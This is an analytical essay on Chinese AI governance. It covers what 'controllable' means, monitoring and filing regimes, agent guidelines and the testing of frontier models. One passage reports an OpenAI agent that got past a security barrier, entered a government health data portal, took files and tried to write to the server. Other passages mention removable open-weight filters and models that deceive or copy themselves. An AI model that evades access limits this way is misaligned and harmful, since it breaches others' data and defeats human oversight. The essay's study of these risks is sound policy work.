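Comments on the October guidelines themselves fit the growth reading best. The speakers don't dismiss the sentence on risk, but they talk mostly about other things. Xinhua quoted Wang Shengxiao, a researcher at the Central Committee's Party School, on the "historic opportunity" of the technological revolution and the need for self-reliance. In a CCTV report carried by Wallstreetcn, experts described AI Plus as a way to renew old industries. They mentioned *anquan* only in connection with the energy supply.

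The NDRC's official gave a reason for haste besides output, which is that using AI widely also improves the technology, because innovation leads to applications and applications lead to more innovation. On this view, delaying deployment also delays research, so precaution has a greater downside than it first appears. The official also called development and *anquan* the two wings of one body and said that China could neglect neither, but this doesn't help a local official decide whether a safety test is worth holding up a factory's new system.

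Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has explained how a government can pursue growth in this way and still deal with danger. Her account appeared in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, published in March 2026, seven months before the guidelines. The planners use the term "trigger-based regulation" in their chapter on emerging and future industries. Under this approach, regulators let companies go ahead without first trying to write complete rules for a technology, tolerate the uncertainty, and step in quickly once a concrete risk emerges. They often put off sweeping measures until the problem is highly visible, systematic and politically salient. China's internet companies grew under this kind of tolerance, and Angela Zhang argues that generative AI has been treated similarly.

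The planners also provide for "sandbox regulation" for technologies that can't get started without new rules. Its purpose, like that of holding back on regulation, is to help the technology spread. Her example is driverless cars. Existing law made no provision for them on public roads, so regulators opened trial zones and gradually worked out liability, insurance and technical standards. Robotaxis now run in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States.

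According to Angela Zhang, one drawback of waiting for a trigger is that sudden swings in regulation frighten investors and entrepreneurs, as China's earlier crackdown on technology companies did. A worse drawback for AI safety is that waiting works only when the early harm is small, visible and reversible. If a company's chatbot gives customers wrong advice about refunds, a regulator can still order a correction after some of them complain. But thousands of people may download an open-weight model before anyone notices that it is good at breaking into computer networks, and no regulator can get the copies back.

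The case of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, roughly follows the pattern. In early 2026 several Chinese agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, warned of its risks, as Concordia AI recorded, and TC260's report on agents proposed eight new standards. But TC260 had made agent safety one of the six priorities in its 2026 work plan, so it may not have been merely reacting.

Other contributors to the DigiChina forum describe how much the leadership expects from AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics notes that the planners repeatedly ask officials to "accelerate" the development and spread of AI.

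Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the business magazine Caixin, had the opposite impression of the same plan. Chen found its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", which was surprising given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 leading language models on one index. If Chen is right, this complicates the growth reading, because a government with its own doubts about AI might mean its cautions seriously, however short they are.

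However, the doubts may be about jobs and have little to do with unsafe systems. According to an AI-generated summary that Caixin printed beside the commentary, the main worry is that 42% of Chinese undergraduates study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and AI could automate much of the work they are training for. The summary adds that state money goes to industrial automation ahead of the most advanced research. A planner with these concerns might slow the replacement of junior engineers but take no interest in testing models for dangerous abilities.

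The writers disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. The planners are eager to see AI in factories, phones and vehicles but are much more reserved about AGI. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, notes that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI, although the five-year plan does. Costigan thinks this restraint is prudent.

Matthew Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, denies in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that the leadership is indifferent to AGI. He argues that frontier research and wide deployment are inseparable parts of one strategy, and points to the AGI institute that Beijing's city government backed in 2020 and to later programmes in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia. If he is right, the brevity of the caution is more troubling, because the leadership is pursuing the most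 capable systems as well as wide deployment.

The main weakness of the growth reading is that its conclusion about China's safety policy is based on a document about another subject. Chinese agencies do much of their detailed work on AI risk in standards and tests. In July 2026, for example, they began building a benchmark to test large models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, as Richard Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

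China's refusal to slow down can be misread in the same way. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms. Yet China released its updated risk framework in the same month, September 2026, and a government can reject a pause its rivals propose while still wanting to know when an AI system is failing.

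### An extension of state control

Colville, the China Media Project researcher who disputes the Carnegie view, bases the control reading on rules that AI companies already have to follow. In March 2025 the CAC released standards for generative AI, which took effect that November and require developers to guard against 31 main risks. Some match international standards, but the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity and social stability. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month.

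A body that played a key part in drafting the standards also helped write sample questions that treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. Colville then asked three approved Chinese chatbots, in English, for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. The chatbots from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and gave assurances about the government's own efforts. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The test was very small, but the answers are what one would expect if the developers had followed the standards.

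Singer relies on a pledge signed by 17 companies, ten of which had also contributed to these standards. Colville concludes that "AI safety" in the pledge probably has the Party's meaning, which puts political security first, and that foreign readers have wrongly assumed that the shared term reflects a shared concern.

The three systems, as named, could serve this purpose. Monitoring would consist of the monthly questions and automatic scans of chatbots' answers. The CAC would receive a risk warning that a forged video of a leader was spreading, and the emergency response would be an order to delete the video and suspend the account that posted it.

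*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang 2026) makes a related argument about how companies build their models. Under the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI, providers must prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. In practice, Wang writes, developers have to keep sensitive material out of the training data and filter the model's output, which makes information control a "core design requirement". The effects can persist after export. Some foreign firms that deployed a DeepSeek model tried to remove its pro-Party bias, and not all succeeded. So although a developer can't recall an open-weight model that proves dangerous, the effects of its political training may remain when the model is used abroad.

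*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) contains the version closest in time to the guidelines, published ten days before them. Channing Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that studies technological competition. Lee argues that the American debate is about safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate is about control against speed. In Lee's account, Americans ask what a model might do and whether it could escape oversight, but the Party's immediate concern is that the spread of AI may weaken its command of information, data and social order. Lee's clearest evidence is a September 2026 essay by the minister of state security, which lists six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) also reported the essay.

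Lee adds that a Chinese developer can lose future business over a politically sensitive answer, so it worries about that sooner than about any future capability threshold. Even a company that took catastrophic risk seriously would have reason to run the political tests first.

Of these analysts, only Johnson interprets the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable". He takes it to mean "shaped by Party priorities for internal security and political-military integration". He wrote this a year before the guidelines, as part of a closing forecast, and gave no separate argument for it.

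The October text gives only slight support to the control reading. Its final part places all the work under the Party's centralised leadership and requires officials to report major matters to the Central Committee and the State Council, but doesn't require them to tell the public anything. Such instructions are routine in central documents, including those on farming and transport. People's Daily was more explicit in June 2026, when it called AI a key variable for national security, but it was commenting on AI in general.

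Task 10 is the best evidence against this reading because it is mostly about AI in industry, and censorship does not protect factory workers from being injured by robots. China also already has a working system for policing what chatbots say, so the leadership had less need to ask for it again. And the guidelines leave coordination to economic planners. Lee describes the NDRC as favoring speed and the CAC and the Ministry of State Security as favoring control, but notes that the two camps blur in practice.

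Those who hold the control reading also accept that some Chinese AI work concerns safety. Colville accepts that the CAC's procedures include protection for users. Lee notes that the CAC's latest framework recognises loss of control and biological risks, and that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for frontier models. Lee argues that the people in China who work on these dangers appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. This is easier to defend than the claim that Chinese AI safety is only censorship, and it leaves room for the three systems to do some ordinary safety work.

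### Where the readings overlap and where they part

The growth and safety readings are easier to combine than they look. Under trigger-based regulation, regulators let a technology spread and intervene later. To succeed, they need monitoring to detect harm, warnings to learn of it in time and a response that can stop it. A leadership that wanted fast growth and few rules in advance would therefore have a strong reason to build all three.

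The control reading is compatible with the other two. AI companies can use the same reporting line to the CAC to report a forged speech or an agent that has started deleting hospital records. In Lee's account of the minister's essay, continued development and adoption depend on political security, so control supports growth.

Colville's evidence also suggests a limit to trigger-based regulation. Regulators may let companies go ahead with most uses of AI, but companies must meet the CAC's standards to complete the filing required before a public launch. On political content, at least, the state doesn't wait for harm. The filing standards cover other risks too, so the contrast isn't perfect, but it gives some idea of which dangers officials think they can risk discovering late.

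The aims conflict when officials have to choose between them. A testing team that spends its month on political questions has less time to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A public warning about faulty diagnostic software would protect patients but might embarrass the ministry that promoted it. A mayor who switches off an unreliable traffic system gives up a showcase for AI Plus. Officials' choices in such cases are better evidence of their priorities than the wording of any document, and they bear on four questions.

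How officials use the word "controllable" is one clue to which reading is right. If they use it for people's ability to correct or stop an AI system, that supports the safety reading. If they mostly mean control over what a system tells the public, that supports the control reading. The word also has an industrial sense, independence from foreign suppliers, which fits the growth reading.

Another question is whether monitoring covers frontier models. Mandatory testing of the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release would be hard to explain as either industrial promotion or censorship. By contrast, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety tests. Voluntary testing is weaker because the developer with the most to hide can decline to take part.

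Warnings also have to reach the companies and people at risk and lead them to act, and someone has to be able to carry out the emergency plans at any hour, even with the AI system down. Warnings that went only to officials, or plans that dealt only with illegal content, would support the control reading.

A national safety system needs bodies with assigned duties, and penalties for neglecting them. The October sentence provides none of these. If the growth reading is correct, most of the duties will stay vague until a serious accident forces the government to define them, while under the control reading they will be strict for political content and loose for nearly everything else.

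## What "controllable" means in Xi Jinping's speeches and official rules

Chinese officials use *kekong* ("controllable") in three senses. The first is operational control, meaning people can direct an AI system and stop it. The second is state control, meaning the government can govern the companies that make AI and the content their products generate. The third is technological independence from foreign suppliers, usually called *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). A system can have any of these without the others. For example, a chatbot may shut down on command and refuse every forbidden question but still run on American chips.

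### One set of guidelines, three meanings

All three meanings appear in the guidelines on AI agents that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued together on 8 May 2026. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), lists safety and controllability first among the principles. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a full translation. In item 6, the agencies ask that users keep "ultimate decision-making authority" over what an agent does by itself, which is operational control. Item 5 is closer to state control, because the agencies want agents to follow "mainstream societal values", with help from institutions experienced in reviewing content. In item 34, they want agents to work with open-source chips, operating systems and models, and China's own open-source communities to concentrate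 more on agents. Geopolitechs connects this with "indigenous controllability" and a wish not to depend entirely on foreign technology.

The drafting agencies do not seem to have regarded "trustworthy" and "controllable" as very different. In the Chinese text, which Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published alongside an English version, agents have to be 安全、可靠、可信, "safe, reliable and trustworthy". "Trustworthy" has replaced "controllable" in the usual list, and "controllable" has moved into a general principle a few words earlier. Yet in the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official quoted Xi's sentence of April 2025, with "controllable" in its usual place, as the background to the same guidelines.

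Other officials have used the phrase to describe the direction of the whole industry. According to China Daily (2025), senior cyberspace and legal officials at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 called for legal "red lines and high lines", ethics guidelines and technical standards so that AI would develop in a safe, reliable and controllable direction. A government can steer an industry this way even if no one can stop a particular machine.

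Chinese regulators sometimes treat the dangers separately. *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, reproduces a list of AI work that needs particular attention. One entry covers models that can mobilise the public or guide "social consciousness", and another covers highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where they could threaten safety or health. The first entry would cover a model that writes persuasive political slogans, even if the model stopped whenever its operator told it to.

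The October sentence best fits the reading of "controllable" as operational control. Its adjectives describe AI, and it omits the word *zizhu* ("independent"), although the NDRC's official used the full compound on the same day. Operators also need monitoring, warning and emergency response when a system goes wrong, whereas these measures would do little to replace American chips. The case against the state-control reading is weaker, because censors also need to detect and stop things.

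### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi gave his fullest account of the subject to an international audience, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In Xinhua's full text of the speech, he begins with the Dartmouth meeting 70 years earlier, where young scholars introduced the idea of artificial intelligence, and groups AI with steam power, electricity and the internet. He then asks the delegates four questions: how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think, how safety can be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up with technology that challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit while the gap between countries grows.

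His four proposals only partly match the questions. In the first, on growth, he asks countries to encourage open-source work and to use AI in both old and new industries. The second is about risk and the third about culture, where he wants AI to respect the diversity of civilisations and wants humanity's common values to shape AI's values. In the fourth, he calls for a larger role for the United Nations and more help for developing countries.

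The passage on risk is headed "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability". Xi says AI should be a "trustworthy tool" for humanity and governments should take seriously the risks both in the technology itself and in its use. They should promote laws and regulations along with the three systems, uphold safety, prevent abuse, and ensure that AI is "always under human control", a phrase from the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. In April 2025 he wanted the same three systems to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The new wording partly answers the question of who should be in control by specifying humans.

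The phrase only partly answers the question of who should have control, because "human" rules out machines but doesn't specify which humans. A chatbot whose every answer passes through a government filter is under human control, and so is one that obeys only its user. Supporters of the control reading and the safety reading can therefore accept the phrase equally easily.

In the next sentence Xi asks countries to oppose overstretching "national security" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He doesn't name a country, but American restrictions on chip exports to China fit the description. China has also used security powers over AI. According to the summary beside Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026), the authorities blocked the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up based in Singapore, in late April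 2026 and ordered the parties to undo the deal. Xi objects to other governments' use of the concept and does not promise in the speech to narrow China's own use of it.

When Xi describes China's own work, he returns to the older formula. He says China keeps improving its laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", so that this "thousand-*li* horse" (a legendary fast horse) can run both quickly and steadily. The comparison fits the idea of operational control, since a fast horse needs a rider who can rein it in, but it also makes clear that Xi wants AI to develop quickly.

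Near the end he says that the faster the technology advances, the more precisely governments have to judge how much to regulate, and the more promptly they have to improve measures against loss of control. The Chinese term for "loss of control", *shikong* (失控), shares its second syllable with *kekong*. This is the closest Xi comes to expressing the fear that AI might escape human control. But *shikong* is also an everyday word, used for example when a car skids off the road, and he gives no example of what he means.

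Much of the rest concerns China's standing abroad. Xi welcomes the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization and offers developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also promises AI cooperation centres for six regional and international groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xinhua's short English report, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), includes human control and the objection about national security, but leaves out the three systems and the measures against loss of control, which were how Xi proposed to achieve his aims.

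Two days later, Xinhua published a Chinese commentary on the passage about risk. Its reporters defined a "trustworthy" tool as safe, reliable and controllable, and wrote that China was acting to stop AI from getting out of control and damaging human well-being. As evidence, they listed the amended Cybersecurity Law (which now covers AI), special rules on generative AI and deepfakes, and ethics standards. The aim they describe is mostly operational. Several of the measures they listed regulate companies and what their products generate.

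### Human control in the talks with Trump

Xi has since spoken of human control twice with Donald Trump. At the White House on 24 September 2026, according to Xinhua, he said that humans should maintain *guankong* (管控, "management and control") over AI technology and that the two countries should jointly prevent its abuse. The headline of the Business Times article *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts his request for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

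Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's account, Xi said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI is always under human control. This is one sentence at the end of a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. In the same account, Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "superintelligence". *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen Gehui, 2026), a report from Chinese state television, explains that this has been his administration's official name for AI since an order of 29 September. Trump was less interested in common rules, to judge by the title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

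The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described something more specific, an agreement on military AI that he counted among the major achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He told the television channel CNBC that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

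Bessent's two statements differ in scope. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break a rule about "any" decision, but perhaps not one about "major" actions. Requiring people to be "involved" is also a low standard. Chen Gehui retells a CNN story about an American patrol at sea in which an AI system for analysing intelligence misidentified an ordinary merchant ship as one carrying nuclear material. The crew had begun preparing to board when an officer looked into the report and discovered that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot's help. People were involved throughout, but only that officer's extra check prevented the boarding.

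The Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks doesn't mention weapons or the armed forces in connection with AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work. Without those details, it is unclear exactly what either army has to do differently. The two leaders may well have agreed on it in conversation, but Bessent was describing his own president's success.

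An earlier understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden is narrower and much firmer. In Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly. Chen Gehui's report shows that Chinese state television was still presenting this as both leaders' position in October 2026. The nuclear part covers a single decision about one kind of weapon, so it is fairly clear what would violate it, although neither government offered the other a way to check. Bessent's version would cover far more military activity, but it depends on one official's description.

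Both understandings concern only operational control. Neither government wants its own weapons to act without orders, and each can agree to human control without accepting the other's policies on chatbots, censorship or chips. That may be why the two countries found human control of weapons easier to discuss than regulation.

### Approval, interruption and responsibility

The Central Committee and the State Council published the October guidelines between Xi's two meetings with Trump. The drafters could have used Xi's stronger phrase, "always under human control", but they kept "controllable". "Controllable" means that people are able to control a system, whether or not they do, while "always under human control" means that they actually do. Neither phrase requires someone to be watching at all times, as "under constant human oversight" would. The drafters copied the whole sentence from April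 2025, so the wording is probably weak evidence of their intentions, but it leaves officials free to decide how much human attention a system needs.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order medicines. It could require a pharmacist to approve every order before the agent sends it, let the agent send orders alone but give the pharmacist a way to halt it, or rely on records that show afterwards which order was wrong and who is responsible. Approval prevents the most mistakes, but it takes up the time that the agent was supposed to save. Halting the agent helps only if someone notices the problem soon enough. Holding people responsible afterwards gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't protect a patient who has already taken the wrong drug.

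The May 2026 guidelines on agents contain elements of all of these. On approval, the three agencies ask for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. They don't say which decisions belong in which group. Geopolitechs lists some questions that will need answers, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, approve loans or control industrial equipment. The user has the final say over the agent, but only within limits that the state sets, because the whole arrangement must comply with the law, social morality and ethical norms.

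To make agents interruptible, the agencies want developers to build tools that can detect, block and reverse "non-compliant" behaviour, with people and machines reviewing and intercepting it together. An unauthorised payment would count as non-compliant, and so presumably would a forbidden political message. In sensitive sectors, regulators may require companies to file their agents with the authorities, test them and recall them. For office work and entertainment, the agencies rely mainly on self-assessment and the platforms' own rules. The pharmacist, the supplier and the regulator might therefore all be able to stop a hospital's agent, perhaps for different reasons.

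On responsibility, the agencies propose verifiable, traceable records of agents' behaviour, possibly using blockchain. A government committee had already separated responsibility from control in its 2021 ethical norms, which list "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" and "strengthen responsibility" as two of six basic requirements (Chinese text reproduced by Sun Yat-sen University). CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), notes that the committee did not specify how anyone would enforce the norms or punish violations.

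TC260, the standards committee, gave the most direct Chinese statement of operational control in its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0 on 19 May 2026. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based international organisation, the committee wants to ensure "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". It asks for control, emergency response and intervention at key stages, and for people to retain "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction". The phrase "key stages" means that a person doesn't have to watch everything.

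The committee divided the work among those who make, supply and use AI. According to its own explanation, in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), developers must keep their systems transparent, controllable and traceable. Service providers must let people opt out and must have a means of intervening in an emergency. Users should obey the law and use AI sensibly. In the hospital, the developer would keep the records, the supplier would provide the emergency stop, and the pharmacist would keep thinking about the orders.

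The last part is hard to achieve in practice. TC260 warned against letting AI replace too much human decision-making and advised users not to depend on it. A pharmacist who approves 300 orders a day and has never found a mistake may stop reading them. The hospital would still have an approval step, and an inspector would find a human in charge, but the agent would in effect be making the decisions. Control in this sense covers more than being able to switch the AI off. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that the law professor Zhang Linghan emphasised that human leadership must not weaken, while Fan Kefeng of a state standards institute said that AI was moving from generating content into assisting decisions and controlling things.

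Companies are under little pressure to follow the advice. Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, and TC260 describes it as a reference. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes in *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* that it creates no new rules. Although the advice is the clearest Chinese account of people's control over machines, SESEC says TC260 gives the highest priority to national interest and social order, with individual well-being after them. On 1 July, TC260 followed it with a practice guideline on agents, which covers their use from the first assessment to the final shutdown, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

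All these arrangements rely on an agent staying within the limits people set. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think this is safe to assume. They think that AI could escape control only if it were given unlimited resources and permissions, and that people can always restrict its computing power, credit and access, or switch it off.

A case in Chen Gehui's report complicates this view. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security barrier blocked it. The agent found another way in, entered a government health institute's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI discovered this only in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September. The agent got round the restrictions on its access, and OpenAI couldn't interrupt something it hadn't noticed, though this is far from a machine that nobody can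 switch off. Limits on permissions are worth having, and the Chinese experts are right that many frightening scenarios ignore them, but they can't replace monitoring.

### The minister of state security's version

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, worried about a different loss of control when he wrote about AI in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, in September 2026. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his warning that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale. He called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security".

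He also wrote that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems, that foreign intelligence agencies use it to collect sensitive data, and that careless Chinese users send such data abroad by typing it into foreign AI products. In these examples the AI does what its user wants, but the Chinese state can't control the user, the information or the data, and an off switch held by a foreign intelligence agency wouldn't help the state.

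Chen Yixin's proposals use the same vocabulary as the October sentence. He wanted an AI security supervision platform to strengthen risk monitoring and give early warnings, along with stricter security reviews, faster lawmaking and more research on chips and basic software. His programme thus combines state control with technological independence. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, concluded that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

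His argument also fits awkwardly with Xi's objection to overstretching national security. Like Xi, he criticised countries that restrict technology in the name of security. But in Cowhig's (2026) translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he also wants officials to apply a "holistic approach to national security" to AI, covering public opinion, industry and social governance. The two positions are compatible if the objection applies only to foreign governments. China took a similar line in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, opposing the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems, according to the Chinese text reproduced by Secrss, a cybersecurity news site.

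Chen Yixin's magazine article shows that an agency likely to be involved in monitoring can use Xi's words for a programme in which people's ability to stop a machine is a minor concern. It doesn't settle what the October sentence means. Chen runs a security service and could be expected to write about enemies, and some of the dangers he described, such as attacks on power or water systems, would worry any government. The article also has no more legal force than TC260's advice.

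### Evidence that would separate the meanings

The next binding rules will be better evidence than further speeches of which kind of control takes priority. In the guidelines on agents, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT supported mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. A standard requiring a medical agent to get a doctor's approval before changing a prescription, and to stop when told to, would give operational control legal force. If the media standards come first and cover values in detail, while those for hospitals and vehicles remain vague, state control will have taken priority.

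The first recalls of agents would also help clarify what "controllable" means, if the authorities publish their reasons. Regulators could recall a system for deleting patients' records or for giving a politically unacceptable answer, and a few cases should reveal a pattern. The data collected by Chen Yixin's supervision platform would help in the same way, because reports of agents exceeding their permissions would serve a different purpose from a feed of politically sensitive posts. Government purchasing rules could show whether "controllable" also means technological independence, since officials could treat it as a requirement for Chinese chips and software, whatever the system does.

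A national AI law would be the strongest evidence of what "controllable" means. Chinese scholars have drafted one, translated by CSET, that includes an article called "Principle of Human Intervention". The article would require developers and providers to assess and explain the safety risks of their products and to set up human supervision and audit mechanisms. If the government kept that article in its own bill and specified who must be able to intervene, and when, "controllable" would finally be defined precisely enough to determine whether a company had complied.

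## Whether technology monitoring reaches the most capable models

Chinese regulators know most about AI services that are open to the public, and they mainly check the content those services produce. They do much less to check whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. In China, most published work on such abilities comes from research institutes and developers, who do it voluntarily.

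### What companies file and what the CAC tests

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to offer its own language model to the Chinese public as a chatbot. Under the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and most popular chatbots fall into this category. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which passes the application to the national CAC. It submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. In practice, it has to complete this process before launch.

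Algorithm filing alone is an older and lighter requirement. The CAC introduced it in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see next on a video or shopping app. Providers must submit the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting a service. This gives the CAC a register of algorithms but little information about how powerful they are.

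If another company builds a travel app on the Hangzhou company's model, it normally only has to register the app with the provincial office, which is a shorter procedure than filing, because the model has already been filed.

The safety assessment covers the 31 risks in the standard that took effect in November 2025. Eight concern "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two concern accuracy and reliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. Staff draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's question bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Officials can also put their own questions to the model.

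All 31 risks are faults in what a model produces or in the data it learned from. A tester might find that a chatbot defamed a businessman or repeated a forbidden slogan. But testing for these risks doesn't measure how often the model can write a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to get into someone else's system. In an earlier version of these requirements, written in February 2024, TC260 told providers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological weapons, but it attached no test to any of these dangers.

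After the launch, the CAC and other authorities can inspect the service. The company then has to explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works, and give inspectors technical help. Inspectors could use these powers to ask about hacking, but the 2023 measures don't require it.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors (hidden ways in) in open-source components, and the strength of models' guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of a state institute for cyberspace research described a layered system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Wang's comments suggest that the authorities have yet to make much of this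 routine. He didn't mention dangerous capabilities, so filling all the gaps he named would still leave those capabilities untested.

### In-house models and downloadable weights

The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The Hangzhou company could therefore train a much stronger model, use it to write the company's software for six months, and never file it. The exemption makes sense for a university laboratory with a small experimental model. But developers usually use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can, so the CAC would learn of new capabilities late.

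It is less clear how the measures apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public, including through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). A company that downloads a model and turns it into a public chatbot in China is clearly providing a service. A developer that only uploads the weights may not be, and someone who runs the model on a private computer certainly isn't.

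In practice, China's large developers usually offer a chatbot as well as the weights, so the CAC does see a version of the model. However, the chatbot often includes software that screens questions and answers, and people who download the weights don't have to use it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, anyone with the weights can trivially switch such filters off. Safety training inside the model is harder to avoid, but a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. A chatbot can therefore pass all the CAC's tests while the same model, without these safeguards, does things the CAC has never seen.

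The leadership may be moving to close this gap. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis, Cheung and Wang (2026) argue that the leadership is converging on a tiered approach. Developers would release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. They consider a general ban on open weights unlikely because these help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give domestic chipmakers a model to optimise for.

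The trade publication Compliance Week has outlined how the existing filing could be used to control the release of frontier models. Agencies and trusted institutions would test a model first, customers would then use it through a monitored API, and consumers would later get a reduced version. The filing would include real-name registration and logging. According to the publication, open weights would be the hardest decision, because they are also China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad. Early testing could reveal that a model is good at hacking, while real names and logs would mostly show the authorities who is using it and for what.

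### What TC260 counts as a risk

TC260 has described in some detail the dangers that the filing tests omit. It has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first came out on 9 September 2024 and was meant to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to the introduction to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, told the state broadcaster in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 1.0 concentrated on flaws within AI systems and on dangers in their use. Version 2.0 gave more attention to wider consequences, such as effects on jobs and ethics.

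Version 2.0, of September 2025, also introduced principles for grading risks by severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) found that this version paid much more attention to open-source models, which Chinese developers were releasing in large numbers, and covered catastrophic risks in more depth. The committee added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap".

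TC260 and a group of institutes and companies then wrote version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, and it came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by source. Inherent risks are weaknesses in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI wrongly or maliciously, or when an agent or robot goes wrong while operating. Derivative risks are the effects on society, culture and the environment, and at the extreme they include AI escaping human control.

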